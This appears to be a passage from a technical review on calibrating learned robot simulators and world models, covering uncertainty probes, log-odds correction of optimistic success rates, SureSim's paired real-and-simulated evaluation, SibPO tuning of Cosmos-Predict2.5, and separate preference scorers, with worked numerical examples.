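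A map of uncertain pixels doesn't show how likely a grasp is to work. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to estimating this in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*. Their simulator makes a single prediction for each action, so a secure grasp and a risky one can look equally successful. They leave the simulator unchanged and train a separate network on its predictions, paired with the real final positions of points on the object, to turn each prediction into a heatmap of where those points are likely to end up in reality.

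Researchers checked the heatmaps' probabilities by executing 5,117 action sequences in a simulated block-lifting task. The block rose 3% of the time when the predicted probability of lifting was below 2%, and 91% of the time when it was at least 98%, so the highest forecasts were slightly too confident. A planner that used the whole heatmap succeeded in 86.3% of episodes, compared with 73.5% for one that used only the heatmap's peak and 59.8% for one that used an ordinary position estimate. The first two planners used the same heatmaps, so the gain of nearly 13 points came from using all the probabilities instead of only the peak.

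None of these experiments used a preference-tuned simulator, so whether the uncertainty estimates remain reliable after such tuning is untested. They may not, because tuning changes the internal features that a probe reads and can change how often a predicted success turns out to be real. A developer could test a probe before tuning, after tuning, and after retraining it on the tuned simulator. If retraining restores the probe's accuracy, the predictions still contain the necessary information. No probe can separate good grasps from bad ones if tuning has made them identical inside the simulator.

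Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, argue that checks based on a simulator's own knowledge often fail in the same places the simulator does. They use two other models. One learns from video without action labels and proposes plausible future states, and the other infers an action that would lead to each state. The simulator then predicts the result of that action, and a large mismatch with the proposed state marks an action worth trying in the real environment. Across nine simulated tasks, this doubled the sample efficiency of training the simulator. However, the method would catch optimism only if the proposed futures included failures, because the predictions of a simulator that shows every grasp succeeding will match any proposed future in which the cup is lifted.

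### Correcting a success rate with real trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 83% of many simulated rollouts but in only 20 of 50 real trials (40%). The log-odds are 1.59 and −0.41, so the simulator's log-odds are too high by about 2. The developer can subtract 2 from them, which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2. This correction suits a simulator tuned toward success, because the tilt shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount.

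The correction is useful for a second policy that nobody has run on the robot, since for the policy in the trials it only returns the 40% that the developer already knew. If the second policy scores 90% in the simulator, its corrected estimate is 55%. The success rate measured in the trials has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, which is 0.29 in log-odds. This gives the second policy a 95% range of about 41% to 68%, even if the same shift applies to both policies.

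Often it won't. In the next table, the first policy uses a firm grip in half its attempts and a weak grip in the rest. The simulator is accurate about firm grips but far too optimistic about weak ones.

| Grip | Real success | Simulated success | After subtracting 2 from the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 75% | 75% | 29% |
| Weak | 5% | 91% | 58% |
| Equal mix | 40% | 83% | 40% |

The correction is accurate for the mixture of grips but badly wrong for each grip on its own. If the policy trains in this simulator, it will learn to use only weak grips. Its corrected score will rise from 40% to 58% while its real success rate falls to 5%.

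Yin and colleagues make the general point in their work on PlayWorld that a simulator's usefulness depends on its accuracy for the situations and actions the policy produces. Malik and colleagues' procedure accounts for this by refitting the correction after every round of real experience. If a developer measures the shift once and then trains the policy for a long time, the measurement may no longer apply to what the policy does.

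Correcting only the average success rate can give the wrong answer even when tuning shifts the log-odds equally in every situation. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time in half of all starting situations and 5% of the time in the rest also averages 40%. If tuning adds 2 to the log-odds in every situation, the simulated average is 62%. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds of that average gives 18% instead of 40%. Correcting each situation before averaging would give the right answer, but it requires enough rollouts to see some failures in each situation. If all eight rollouts in a situation succeed, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so subtracting 2 leaves the estimated success rate at 100%.

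### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, avoid assuming that the error has any particular shape. Their method, SureSim, pairs each real trial with a simulated run from the same starting conditions and adds many more simulated runs. In its simplest version, the estimate is

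average of the extra simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

If the extra simulator runs average 83%, and in the 50 pairs the simulator averages 81% and the robot 40%, the estimate is 83% − (81% − 40%) = 42%. Subtracting the gap between simulator and robot removes the simulator's average bias for this policy, even if the bias varies from one situation to another. The paired and extra situations must come from the same distribution, and a new policy needs new pairs.

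The researchers tested SureSim with a real Franka arm, a conventional physics simulator and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Using 60 pairs of real and simulated trials plus 700 extra simulated objects reduced the average width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers limited the second policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

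Badithela and colleagues also tried control variates, a related technique that uses the measured correlation to set the simulator's weight. In a test with one simulator standing in for reality, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs. SureSim's intervals have a guarantee that holds for small samples.

An optimistic simulator can eliminate the saving. Suppose each trial either succeeds or fails, with a success rate of 83% in the simulator and 40% in reality, and assume generously that the simulator shows success in every pair where the robot succeeds. The difference between the real and simulated results is then −1 in 43% of pairs and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.245. The real results alone have a variance of 0.24, so the developer would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. Averaging many simulated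 runs for each pair, as SureSim does, could recover some of the benefit, as could first correcting the forecasts with a separate set of trials.

Badithela and colleagues leave video simulators to future work. Pairing simulated trials with real ones should be easier with a video simulator, because it can start from the camera image taken just before the real trial.

### Keeping preferences out of the forecast

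Developers would have less to correct if tuning didn't change the probabilities of outcomes. They could reward only a video's appearance, but a preference for tidy clips may still favour videos that show success, and the usual checks won't reveal this bias. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA describes checking its tuned Cosmos-Predict2.5 model with the tuning reward and with human votes between videos, neither of which measures how often the model shows success when the real attempt would fail.

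Giving the reward model access to the actions mainly helps it detect when a simulated arm does not follow its commands. Ye and colleagues describe their reward of this kind as more objective than human preferences, but it can still miss other errors, such as a cup that rises without being touched.

Rewarding agreement with real outcomes addresses the forecast itself, but the result depends on how agreement is scored. *Persistent Robot World Models* and similar methods compare each generated video with a single recording, which favours the more common outcome. SibPO, a method from Li and colleagues, corrects this by also comparing each video with the others generated from the same starting point. In the simplest version, a video gains one point for matching the recorded outcome and loses, on average, a fraction of a point equal to the share of the other videos that show the same outcome as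 it does.

Suppose an action succeeds 40% of the time in the recordings and 83% of the time in the simulator. A video showing success receives an average reward of 0.40 − 0.83 = −0.43, and one showing failure receives 0.60 − 0.17 = +0.43. Training makes failures more common until the simulator also succeeds 40% of the time, when both average rewards are zero. The full method gives extra weight to outcomes that the simulator rarely generates. It also replaces GRPO's normalisation, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would exactly cancel the correction when there are only two outcomes.

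Li and colleagues tested SibPO on the 2B version of Cosmos-Predict2.5. The next table covers the spread of landing times for falling objects, forecasts of whether two objects will touch, and errors in individual videos of real falling objects.

| Further training | Spread of landing times (1 is correct) | Brier score for contact | Error in real-object videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.255 | 12.0 |
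| Likelihood | 0.81 | 0.250 | 9.4 |
| Reward for matching the recording | 0.55 | 0.281 | 8.9 |
| SibPO | 0.86 | 0.239 | 8.9 |

Rewarding a match with the recording improved individual videos as much as SibPO did, but made the forecasts worse. A developer who checked only the quality of individual videos would have missed this. SibPO's forecasts weren't very informative either, since a constant forecast of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. In a separate test with five robot policies and ten tasks, SibPO's error in estimated success rates was 11.2 percentage points, versus 12.9 for the best previously published method.

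SibPO makes a simulator match its recordings, so if the recordings contain too few failures, the simulator's videos will too. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) explains that reweighting the data can help where the relevant actions are rare, but not where nobody took them. Retraining a simulator on its own videos adds no evidence about the missing actions, so someone has to execute them.

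Preferences are safest in a separate scorer, with the simulator still trained on likelihood. Many older learned simulators already have this structure. As Mei and colleagues describe in their robotics survey, one network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the reward from that state. Suppose the simulator gives a fast movement an 80% chance of success and a slow one 75%. If a user who dislikes fast movements subtracts 0.1 from the fast one's score, the planner will choose the slow one, but both forecasts stay the same. Another user can apply different preferences to the same simulator without the developer having to audit its forecasts again.

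*DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a separate value model to rank short simulated rollouts of a VLA policy's candidate actions, without retraining the policy. The scores don't have to be calibrated as long as they rank the rollouts consistently. Yin and colleagues' block-lifting results also show how much a better score can help when the simulator and planner stay the same.

The scorer should distinguish a failed task from an inaccurate video. Chen and colleagues do this in HaWMPO, where the hallucination detector learns from recorded successes and failures, and an accurate video of a failure doesn't count as a hallucination. A single score for both would penalize accurate videos of failures, which are the simulator's most useful warnings.

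A separate scorer doesn't remove optimism that the simulator learned from its data, and a policy can still exploit the scorer's mistakes. But those mistakes are easier to find than a shift inside the simulator, because a developer can start by running the scorer on real recordings with known outcomes.
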